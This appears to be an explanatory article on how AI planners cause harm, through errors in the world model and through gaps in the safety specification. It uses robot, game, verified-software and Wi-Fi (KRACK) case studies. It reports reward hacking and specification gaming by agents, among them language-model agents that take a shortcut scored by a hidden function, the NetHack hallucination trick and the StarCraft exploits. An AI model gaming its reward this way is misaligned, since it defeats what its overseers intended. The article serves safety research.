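# Exploiting errors in the world model and exploiting gaps in the safety specification

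## What a planner is given, and two ways a plan that looks safe can do harm

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the outcome of each available course of action and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Route finders, chess programs and many robots work this way. When a bad choice could injure someone, engineers restrict the planner to plans whose predicted risk of harm is low enough. The planner then depends on a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes that count as harm and sets the maximum acceptable risk of them.

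Harmful plans can get past this check in two ways. The world model may be wrong, so that a plan predicted to be safe is actually dangerous. Or the predictions may all be correct, but the specification leaves out the harm the plan does to people. The resulting accidents can look alike from the outside, but the two problems need different fixes, and a more accurate world model can lead the planner to a harmful plan that the specification fails to rule out.

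### The basic terms

A world model can be a set of equations that an engineer wrote down or a neural network that learned from recordings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model in general form as a function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. One distribution is enough to represent ordinary chance, such as a wheel that slips one time in fifty. The set represents uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. A plan may be a fixed list of steps or a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on all earlier observations and actions.

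They also treat the safety specification as a function. It takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the policy passes if the number is in a permitted range. The number might be the probability of a collision, with a limit of one in a million. Part of a specification may come from training. For example, an engineer can write the rule in logic and use a neural network to recognise an injured person.

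Intended harm is what the people concerned want avoided, whether or not the specification captures it. The formal system of Dalrymple and colleagues has four parts: a policy, a world model, a specification, and a verifier that computes or estimates the specification's number. Intended harm is not one of them and enters the system only to the extent that somebody wrote it down. Whose intentions count depends on the context, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that people can easily reconstruct an "intention" after something has gone wrong, so the term is useful only if they settle what they want avoided before the plan runs.

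Writing down what counts as harm is hard. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Someone still has to choose the default and score every outcome. In practice, engineers often use a proxy instead, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the harm.

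A cautious planner that is uncertain about the world can keep a model set, which contains several world models it treats as possible. In worst-case planning, it accepts a plan only if the plan meets the specification under every model in the set. A certificate is a checkable proof or bound showing that a plan meets the specification relative to a world model or a model set. Certificates are central to the guaranteed-safe AI proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues.

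### A robot with a chemical to deliver

Suppose a robot must carry a flask of a toxic chemical across a building, and people want no one exposed to the fumes. The engineers can't directly measure whether someone has inhaled the fumes, so they use a gas sensor and write a specification that limits the chance of its alarm going off to 1% on any delivery. Every route carries some risk of exposure, so suppose also that people would accept a 1% chance of exposure per delivery.

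There are two world models. In M1 the building's ventilation works, and in M2 it fails. The robot can go down the corridor, cut through a storeroom that has no gas sensor, or take the time to pack the flask in a sealed container. The value column scores each option for speed and convenience.

| Plan | Value | Alarm, M1 | Exposure, M1 | Alarm, M2 | Exposure, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
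| Storeroom without a sensor | 9 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Sealed container | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A planner that relies on M1 finds that all three plans keep the chance of an alarm below 1%, so it chooses the corridor for its value of 10. That choice is acceptable if the ventilation works, but if M2 is true, one delivery in five exposes someone.

Model exploitation means choosing a plan that looks good or safe only because the world model is wrong about it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term became common after 2018, although engineers had worried about "model bias" well before that. "Exploitation" doesn't imply intent, since a planner that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to choose the plans that the model overrates most. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) give a harmless example, in which agents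 pass through the walls of a simulated maze, and a harmful one, in which a robotaxi had no representation of a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along.

Now suppose the planner knows that M2 is true. The corridor is ruled out because its predicted alarm rate is 20%. The storeroom passes at 0% because it has no sensor to set off, and the container passes at 0.8%. The planner chooses the storeroom, which scores 9 to the container's 6, and 30% of deliveries expose someone. The planner's predictions were all correct, and M2 includes the 30% exposure rate, but the specification doesn't refer to that rate.

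The storeroom is a specification gap, a set of outcomes that the specification allows even though they are harmful in the intended sense. Specification exploitation means choosing a plan that satisfies the specification by using such a gap. When the faulty rule is a reward function, which gives the planner a score to maximise, this is usually called reward hacking. The planner scores well on the stated reward while doing worse on the intended one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Krakovna and colleagues in defining a closely related term, "specification gaming", as behaviour that meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome.

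*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a small test world much like the storeroom. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a shortcut passes over a tile where it is punished only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half the runs. The designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not the supervisor is there, and they score it with a second, hidden function that represents what they want. They call a problem a robustness problem if the hidden function equals the visible reward, and a specification problem if the two differ.

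Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into a text version of the same grid. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. This gap is clear, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems, because all the models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and the prompts explained neither the goal nor the punishment. The storeroom robot, by contrast, picks its route because the sensor is missing. With a working sensor in the room, its plan would fail the 1% limit.

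A gap in the safety specification can also go unexploited. The planner that relied on M1 had the storeroom on its list too, with the same 0% alarm and 30% exposure, but chose the corridor because its value was one point higher. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a difference between stated and intended goals is dangerous only if optimising the stated goal can select behaviour that violates the intended one. In this example, that became possible when the planner learned the truth about the ventilation and the corridor no longer competed with the storeroom.

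That is a problem for the idea that more capable systems will simply be safer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, uses the word "mistakes" for harm that the system did not know it would cause. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so a major part of the remedy is to make systems more capable. This is sound advice for the corridor, but it doesn't help with the storeroom, and in this table the better-informed planner does more harm, 30% against 20%. The size of that difference depends on the numbers in the example, but nothing in the planner's rule prevents such a difference.

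A perfect specification also doesn't help a planner with a bad world model. If we rewrite the rule to limit exposure instead of alarms but leave the planner with M1, it still takes the corridor, where M1 predicts 0.5% exposure. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes agents that reason with a careful definition of harm, but acknowledges that a misspecified model can still lead them to cause harm. If M2 is true, only a planner with both M2 and the rewritten rule takes the sealed container.

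### Splitting the error

How much of a bad surprise comes from the world model, and how much from the specification? For any one plan, write S for the probability of harm as specified (an alarm) and H for the probability of intended harm (an exposure). The planner predicted S in its model. What people care about is H in the true world. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract a middle quantity, S in the true world:

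H(true) − S(model) = [S(true) − S(model)] + [H(true) − S(true)]

The first bracket is the part due to the world model. It measures how much greater the specified harm is in the true world than in the model. The second is the part due to the specification, the intended harm it omits even when the facts are right.

With M1 believed and M2 true, the planner predicts 0.5% harm for the corridor and the true figure is 20%. The error of 19.5 points splits into 19.5 + 0. For the storeroom it predicts 0% and the truth is 30%, which splits into 0 + 30. (The shares can depend on whether one corrects the world model or the specification first, a complication for robots that learn both, though with these figures either order gives the same answer.)

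The sum is exact, but the brackets can have opposite signs. If the alarm also went off for harmless cleaning fluid, the second bracket would be negative and could cancel the error from an optimistic world model. So a total error of zero doesn't prove that both parts are sound.

Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward, has a formal relative of this split called the simulation lemma. It bounds how far a policy's value in a model can stray from its value in the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version, for rewards between 0 and 1, as

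ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward, ε_T the largest error in the transition probabilities, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They then prove the tightest possible bound, again by adding and subtracting middle quantities. At γ = 0.99 the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of 0.001 can then shift the value by 0.1, while a transition error of the same size can shift it by about 4.7, because mistakes about where an action leads carry over into every later step. Long plans are therefore especially exposed to errors in the world model. It does not follow that specification errors are minor. The lemma counts the reward error at its worst point, so a single room without a sensor is enough to make ε_R large.

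Much of the routine checking of planners covers only the first bracket. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested for model exploitation by comparing a planner's predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright. The differences were small over three training seeds with ten test runs each, and the paper concluded that the planner was probably not exploiting its model. This check is sensible, but it would find no difference in the storeroom, where the predicted and observed figures are both 0%.

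Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because only some errors affect which plan the planner chooses. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to one world-model variable, which the planner used to tell which goal was active. Of 240 runs, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time, but the model's total prediction error did not reflect any of this variation in outcomes.

### The substitution test

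The split needs probabilities that may not be available to anyone. A rougher test needs less information. For a plan that does more intended harm than people accept, the test is whether the plan would still pass the same specification if the true world replaced the model. If it would fail, the error in the world model let it through, and a planner with the facts would have rejected it. If it would pass, the specification has a gap, and no improvement to the world model will make the planner reject that plan.

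If M2 is the true world, the corridor plan fails at 20% against a limit of 1%, while the storeroom plan passes at 0%. A certificate would not change this, because a verifier could correctly prove that the storeroom plan meets the specification under M2. It may not be possible to close every such gap in the specification in advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a foolproof specification could have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

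The test gives only a yes or a no, so mixed cases need the split as well. A plan might, in the true world, set off the alarm 5% of the time and expose someone 40% of the time. This plan fails the test, so a planner with the right world model would reject it. But the gap accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points of harm, and the planner's next plan may exploit the same gap.

A single accident doesn't establish whether the planner exploited an error in the world model or a gap in the safety specification. Under M2, the sealed container exposes someone in 8 out of 1,000 deliveries, even when the planner predicted that rate correctly and the specification counts every exposure.

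Car makers already sort hazards in a similar way. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 separates specification insufficiencies, such as an incomplete rule for the distance to the car in front, from performance insufficiencies, such as a radar with too short a range. The second category is broader than errors in the world model, since it also includes weak steering and slow computers.

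The right repair depends on whether the fault is in the world model or the safety specification. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm used a world model that predicted a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search could not help, so the researchers ran the planner, collected its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. In the harder setting, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

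When people supply the correction, it can depend on what they are asked. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two imagined runs through a maze, one of which reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. Someone asked which run does the task better may choose the impossible one and so reinforce the error. The same person may well reject that run if asked which one looks physically realistic.

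In practice, the engineers can test a plan against the true world only by running it and reading the instruments that the specification refers to. In the corridor, this exposes the problem quickly, because under M2 the alarm goes off on about one delivery in five. In the storeroom, the alarm stays silent however many people breathe the fumes, so the engineers will learn of the harm only if someone checks for it by other means.

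## A humanoid robot trained inside a faulty learned simulator

A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, which are slow on real hardware and can break things. Some researchers therefore let the robot practise inside a learned world model. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. Their early policies scored well in the model by doing things that are physically impossible.

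The world model has 1.4 billion parameters and generates video. From the most recent camera frames and the commands to the robot's joints, it produces the next frame, ten times per simulated second. A small additional network rewards generated frames that resemble human demonstrations of the task. Each training episode starts from real footage and then runs for 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, on generated frames alone. Training adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the total predicted reward. (The researchers computed that direction with a second, much smaller world model to save computing power, but the simulated frames came from the large one.)

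In one simulated run, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box moved towards the hand even though the hand stayed well away from it. The generated frames showed the lifted box that people wanted, so the policy looked good, but only because the model mispredicted how boxes move.

### Why training finds the errors

A policy's score in the model is its true score plus whatever error the model makes about it:

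score in model = true score + error

Training searches for the highest sum, so a large enough error lets a useless policy beat a good one.

Suppose a world model correctly rates 999 of every 1,000 useless policies as failures and rates the other one as a success. Someone who spot-checks 100 of these policies has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. A search through 100,000 will include about 100 overrated policies and rank them at the top. The G1 policy trained on four million simulated steps, so even rare errors had many chances to occur.

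The errors also tend to lean towards success, because most robot footage shows tasks going right. In such footage, a hand in a lifting pose nearly always holds a box, so a model that has learned the usual order of frames may well add a box when the hand should be empty. Amigo and colleagues don't identify the cause of the jumping box, but this is a plausible one. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that four released robot world models often predicted success for actions that fail. Even after more training on its official data, one model rated 80% of 484 failed action sequences as more likely than not to succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar bias in simulated two-armed tasks, where existing models showed completed grasps that hadn't happened and misjudged policies' success rates by 12.9 percentage points on average. Further training on altered actions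 cut that error to 7.1 points.

Errors then compound, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next one. If the box jumps into the hand at step 20, the remaining 44 frames start from a picture in which the robot is already holding it, and they can all earn reward. The false picture may also be unlike anything in the training footage, which makes further errors more likely. Even if every step carried only an independent 1% chance of a serious error, 47% of 64-step episodes would contain at least one. After the opening footage, the G1's world model never receives another real frame that could correct it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can look before such errors mislead it by more than a chosen amount.)

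It would help if the model's predictions became visibly uncertain where they were wrong. Amigo and colleagues checked this by generating eight predictions from the same start and comparing their spread with the actual error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". The small model also made a cube appear out of nowhere, and policies trained entirely inside it failed every real-world trial.

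### The dream version of Doom

The problem is older than video models of this size. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room in the computer game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and trained a tiny controller with 1,088 parameters inside that model, which they called a dream.

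In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of such behaviour, lists the case under "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The controller received the world model's internal state as input, an unusual advantage similar to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

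As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulated game more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model samples from its predictions. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
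| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10 (the top row), the dream monsters fail to fire whatever the agent does. Nearly every policy therefore gets a perfect score, which is not really clever exploitation, and the scores give training no way to improve the policy. At higher temperatures the fireballs return, and a trick that depends on one precise response from the model stops working reliably. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from, which is probably why the real score drops again at 1.30.

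If the researchers had relied on the dream scores alone, they would have picked the worst of the five controllers. They had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

### Running the exploit on the real robot

Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested a more general fix, repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, adding the recordings to the training data, and retraining the world model and the policy. Their tasks were simple enough for one round to be enough, but the G1 needed seven further rounds.

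In each round, Amigo and colleagues trained a policy until it exploited the model, then ran that policy on the physical robot and recorded the result. They then trained the world model for another 3,000 updates on the original data together with everything collected so far. The rounds added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings each, or 4.4 hours in total. The other 16.5 of the 20.9 hours were general "play", in which the robot handled things without a fixed task. The researchers also explored the simulated scene themselves with a virtual-reality headset, looking for places where it behaved oddly. When they replayed the exploiting policies in the repaired model, the box no longer jumped or slid. (Some exploits used errors in the learned reward network instead, so they retrained that from scratch in every round.)

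There is a theoretical reason to run the exploiting policy rather than just collecting more footage of any kind. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, compare a learned policy with an expert one. They restate a result that splits the real difference in performance into three terms:

- the difference between the two policies inside the model
- the model's error on states that the learned policy visits in reality
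- the model's error on states that the expert visits in reality

Training in the model reduces the first term. Recordings of the learned policy reduce the second, even if the policy is bad, because the states it visits are the ones that matter for that term. They don't necessarily reduce the third. If the policy waits for the box to fly into its hand, the recordings contain no proper grasps for the model to learn from. The standard version of the procedure, which Vemula and colleagues trace to Ross and Bagnell (2012), therefore takes half its data from the learned policy and half from a broader source chosen to cover good behaviour. In the G1 work, the play data could be that broader source.

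Some failures are more useful than others as training data. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through (for example, by loosening the grip or letting go early), and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. Training on the failures widened the gap between the model's ratings of successful and failed actions to 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the same number of fresh failures by a policy. This is probably because the original and altered demonstrations show two outcomes from the same starting point, so the model has to learn what the action changed. Over four training runs, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell from 80% to an average of 38%. On a real arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

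A model can also become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. In the run the paper reports in most detail, the repaired model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On a harder set of tasks, it rated almost no failures as successes, but only because it rated almost everything as a failure, including 99% of the successful attempts.

Judgements of realism can also correct a model without running the robot. For their mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used 1,600 such judgements, mainly on cases where the model was uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the share of moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, the judgements came from a program that knew the true rules, and human judges would make mistakes that it doesn't. The method also depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong, and the small G1 model often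 wasn't.

Amigo and colleagues tested their final policies on three real robots, with ten trials per method on each.

| Training method | Robot arm pushes T-shaped block | Robot dog pushes cube into goal | G1 lifts box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, in the large world model | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in the same model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Their method, in the small world model only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
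| Imitation of human demonstrations | not tested | 6 (cube only had to get near the goal) | 7 |

Eight successes out of ten is a good result for a policy that never practised on a real box. But the paper gives no success rate for a policy trained in the unpatched model, only before-and-after pictures of the exploits, so we can't tell how much the patching contributed. The result also isn't clearly better than imitation, which succeeded seven times without a simulator. PPO succeeded only once, so a repaired model doesn't guarantee a working policy, although PPO may have failed because it learns slowly from images rather than because it found new exploits.

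### How much damage the exploits do

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that policies that exploit their simulator often still work in reality. They had a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours, largely unsupervised, and trained a video world model on the recordings. Inside this model, they further trained policies that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations. On two tasks, one of them folding a towel, this raised success on the real robot by up to 65%, measured over 20 trials per version.

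Yin and colleagues repeated the training in weaker world models for comparison. In several of those runs, the policy learned actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the model, yet many of these policies still worked on the real robot. They suggest that the policies had also learned something useful, and that the situations in which they had learned nonsense never came up. They don't say how many policies this applied to. In a model trained only on human demonstrations, however, exploitation lowered the real success rate. Long training also gradually reduced real performance, even as scores in the model kept rising. They advise stopping training early, based on real trials.

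These findings are compatible if the harm from an exploit depends on whether it replaces the skill. A G1 policy that can get the box in the simulator by striking a pose gains nothing from learning to close its hand. False physics does little harm when a policy relies on it only in situations that never arise.

Imperfect models can be useful in other set-ups too. *WorldSample* (2026) kept the real robot running during training and used a world model to get more out of each trial. The average success rate on five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for a method without the world model.

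Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model's errors in place and reduce the reward for simulated segments that look unreliable. To build a detector, they had the model generate eight-frame segments from recorded actions and compared these with the real footage for appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The detector learned to predict the resulting score, H, from the generated frames and the actions, without the real footage. During training, the reward R for each segment becomes

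(1 − αH) × R

where H is higher for less reliable segments and α sets the strength of the penalty. When people labelled 50 segments as hallucinated or not, the detector ranked a hallucinated segment above a sound one 94% of the time. Image quality alone managed 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no evidence that the physics is right.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Most of that gain came from training in the world model, since the same procedure without the detector reached 60.9%. The detector raised success by 8 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third until the researchers raised α from 0.3 to 1. On a real G1, success over two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, but this was a change from 27 to 32 successes in 40 trials, which is too few trials to be sure of the size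 of the gain.

The penalty is mild. At α = 0.3, an entirely hallucinated success (H = 1) still receives 70% of its reward, which is more than any real failure receives. The penalty will therefore steer training away from an exploit only if the policy can also achieve a real success.

### Surprise as the sign of model exploitation

All these repairs depend on comparing the world model's predictions with reality at some point. When the exploiting policy ran on the physical G1, the world model predicted a box in the hand, but the camera recorded something else. This kind of mismatch is the characteristic sign of model exploitation. The recording is a correct example of what the model got wrong, so it can be used to fix the model without anyone having to decide what counts as harm.

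The storeroom delivery in the earlier example produces no such mismatch, because the planner predicted its outcome correctly. Training the world model on recordings of a thousand storeroom deliveries would not change it, so the planner would choose the storeroom again.

One bad outcome does not prove that a model has underestimated a risk. If a planner predicts alarms on 0.5% of corridor deliveries, an occasional alarm is consistent with its model. But if the true rate is 20%, 20 deliveries will set off about four alarms, and under the planner's model the chance of four or more is about three in a million. By then the engineers can be confident that the model is wrong, but several people may already have breathed the fumes. A G1 that closes its hand on empty air does almost no harm, so its makers could run exploits on purpose.

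Some errors in the world model never cause a surprise. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, the planner avoids the plan and collects no evidence about it. A surprise also shows only that the model was wrong, not that the error led the planner to choose that plan. Replaying the policy in a corrected model, as Amigo and colleagues did, is a better test. If the high score disappears, it depended on the error.

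Their robot dog contrasts with the G1. Its reward network gave 1 point for frames that looked like part of the task and 10 for frames with the cube in the goal. In 64-step episodes, PPO converged to a policy that repeatedly walked up to the cube and backed away, collecting single points. A real robot can do that, so running the policy on the hardware would not have exposed a false prediction. The researchers doubled the episode length to get a PPO policy worth testing on the real robot.

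## Games, coding agents and verified software: when the rules miss what was meant

The robot dog that kept walking up to a cube and backing away was exploiting a faulty reward, not false physics. This kind of failure is easiest to study in computer games. If an agent trains in a game and people judge it in the same game, the simulation cannot misrepresent the real task, so a bad result has to come from the rules.

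*AI Finds A Way* describes an agent trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives between levels 4 and 9 of the dungeon. It appeared to succeed in 40% of its attempts, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. The researchers then found that it was staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. While a character hallucinates, every monster on the screen looks like a different random monster at each step, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward program only checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

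Hallucination is a normal part of the game, so nothing had malfunctioned. The check was a proxy, like the gas sensor in the delivery example. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this trick in the same environment. The researchers suspect theirs did because it explored more deeply, with help from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

The catalogue sorts reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, and the agent earns it with legitimate moves that defeat the purpose of the task. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug in the environment or the absence of a constraint that the designers took for granted.

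In a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents control the soldiers in small battles, and the designers rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One species has shields that grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and shot them down again instead of killing the enemy. The catalogue lists this case under flawed scores.

In other experiments on the same benchmark, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in computer player then fought the battle for them. Their rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going well. The catalogue files this under flawed environments because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. It adds that if they had penalised the agents for the handover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flawed score.

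So how a failure is classified can depend on how it is repaired. The catalogue calls the boundary between classes "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment jointly define the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent kept circling a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. On a different course, the same scoring rule probably would not have led it to circle.

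This division differs from the one between specification gaps and world-model errors. Both StarCraft exploits are specification gaps by the substitution test, because the agents trained in the same game they were judged on.

### The same glitch with two purposes

Exploiting a simulator bug can be either kind of failure. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground.

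Suppose that seekers that surf lose only 5% of rounds in the simulator (the figures here are invented). S is the probability that they lose, which is the harm as specified, and H is the probability that they fail to win by means the designers accept. If the simulated game is the real task, the seekers really win 95% of rounds, but never by means the designers accept. If the simulator stands in for a hall where physical robots will play, surfing fails and the robots lose every round.

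| What the simulator is for | S in the model | S in the true world | H in the true world | Error due to world model | Error due to specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game is the real task | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0 points | 95 points |
| Practice for physical robots | 5% | 100% | 100% | 95 points | 0 points |

The same code and behaviour count as a gap in the specification if the game is the task, but as an error in the world model if the designers are training physical robots. The repair depends on which it is. If the game is the task, the designers can either correct the physics or forbid surfing. If they are training robots, forbidding surfing isn't enough, because the false force stays in the simulator and can make some other impossible move look good.

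Unlike sorting by repair, people can sort by purpose before they have chosen a repair, but they have to know the purpose. The hide-and-seek researchers wanted to see creative strategies that a human player might try, without physics bugs. Their simulator didn't represent any particular place, so it isn't obvious what the "true world" would be in the substitution test.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

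Some software comes with a proof that it works. In formal verification, developers write down what a program must do and what they assume about its surroundings, such as the network and the disk. A computer then checks a proof that the program does what it must whenever the assumptions hold. The assumptions do the job of a world model, and the proof is a certificate. (Software engineers often use "specification" for both the requirements and the assumptions. Here it means only the requirements.)

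In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers. They found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under bad conditions.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | Chapar relied on a network that never delivers a message twice, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one |
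| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported that programs had passed when the prover had crashed |

The 11 false assumptions concerned the "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the operating system. Verdi's developers had assumed that a single read from the network would return a complete request, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In one case the verified code itself failed. The proof didn't cover memory use, and the program ran out of stack space when a server rejoined after missing more than 500,000 requests.

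The IronFleet gap concerns repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive "add 1 to the counter" twice. IronFleet's program discarded the repeats, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the program no longer discarded repeats, and it still passed verification. The gap had done no harm because the programmers wanted repeats discarded anyway. An AI agent told to write the fastest program that passes verification would have a reason to leave out the code that discards them.

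IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They already knew that the specification left out this guarantee and didn't consider it part of what they were proving. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because most applications expect the guarantee. The two sides agreed on the technical facts and differed only over what the specification was meant to cover.

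The other specification bug was a mistake in an example program for Chapar. In the example, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and the program was supposed to check that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, and only when the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

The tool bugs fit neither kind of failure, because they are faults in the verifier. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message from the verification software, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. Even a program that asserted something false could pass verification. This was a practical danger, since IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that crashed the prover.

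The count of 11 to 2 is weak evidence that false assumptions are much more common than bad specifications, because three research prototypes are a small sample and the bugs were counted by where they were. Six of the 11 only made servers crash or hang, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar hadn't tried to prove that their servers would keep responding. A crashed server gives no wrong answers, so it could have satisfied the specification even if the assumptions had been accurate. By the substitution test, those six failures arguably involve specification gaps too.

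The proofs did work for the parts they covered. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the servers use to stay in agreement, which are hard to get right. Four mature unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs between them in one year. The researchers warn against a direct comparison, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

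The researchers could sort the bugs by cause because the developers had written the assumptions and the specification separately, and each could be tested on its own. They tested the assumptions by running the shim layer without the verified program while a tool duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They tested the specification by disabling parts of the program and checking whether it still passed verification. A tool that did this at random rediscovered the IronFleet gap after 18 to 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function it altered. Duplicated packets alone would not have revealed that gap, because the program discarded them correctly.

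### KRACK, an attack that left the proofs intact

A failure is harder to classify when it arises between two parts of a system that have each been proved secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the system that protected almost all modern Wi-Fi networks. In WPA2, a device and an access point first exchange four messages, called the "4-way handshake", to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh key. They then encrypt each packet of data using that key and a packet number. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

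The attack makes the numbers repeat:

1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The device installs the key, replies, and starts numbering its packets.
2. An attacker positioned between them blocks the reply.
3. The access point concludes that its message was lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet number.

The device then encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. To encrypt a message m, it combines m with a string of bits k, the keystream, which depends on the key and the packet number. The combination is "exclusive or" (⊕), which cancels out when applied twice. If two messages share a keystream, then

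(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who can guess the first message can therefore read the second without learning the key. The key stays secret, as the handshake proof guaranteed. Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the two parts had been proven secure separately but not in combination.

This was a gap in the specification for the handshake proof and an error in the world model for the encryption proof. The handshake's specification required a secret key but didn't limit how often a device could install it. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and without that limit the assumption was false on real devices.

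The fix made devices install each key only once. Researchers later built a formal model that covered both parts and allowed an attacker to exploit repeated numbers. The attack appeared in the model when they left out the countermeasures. Once these were included, the researchers could prove that the keys and the handshake were secure.

### Can AI agents write the specification?

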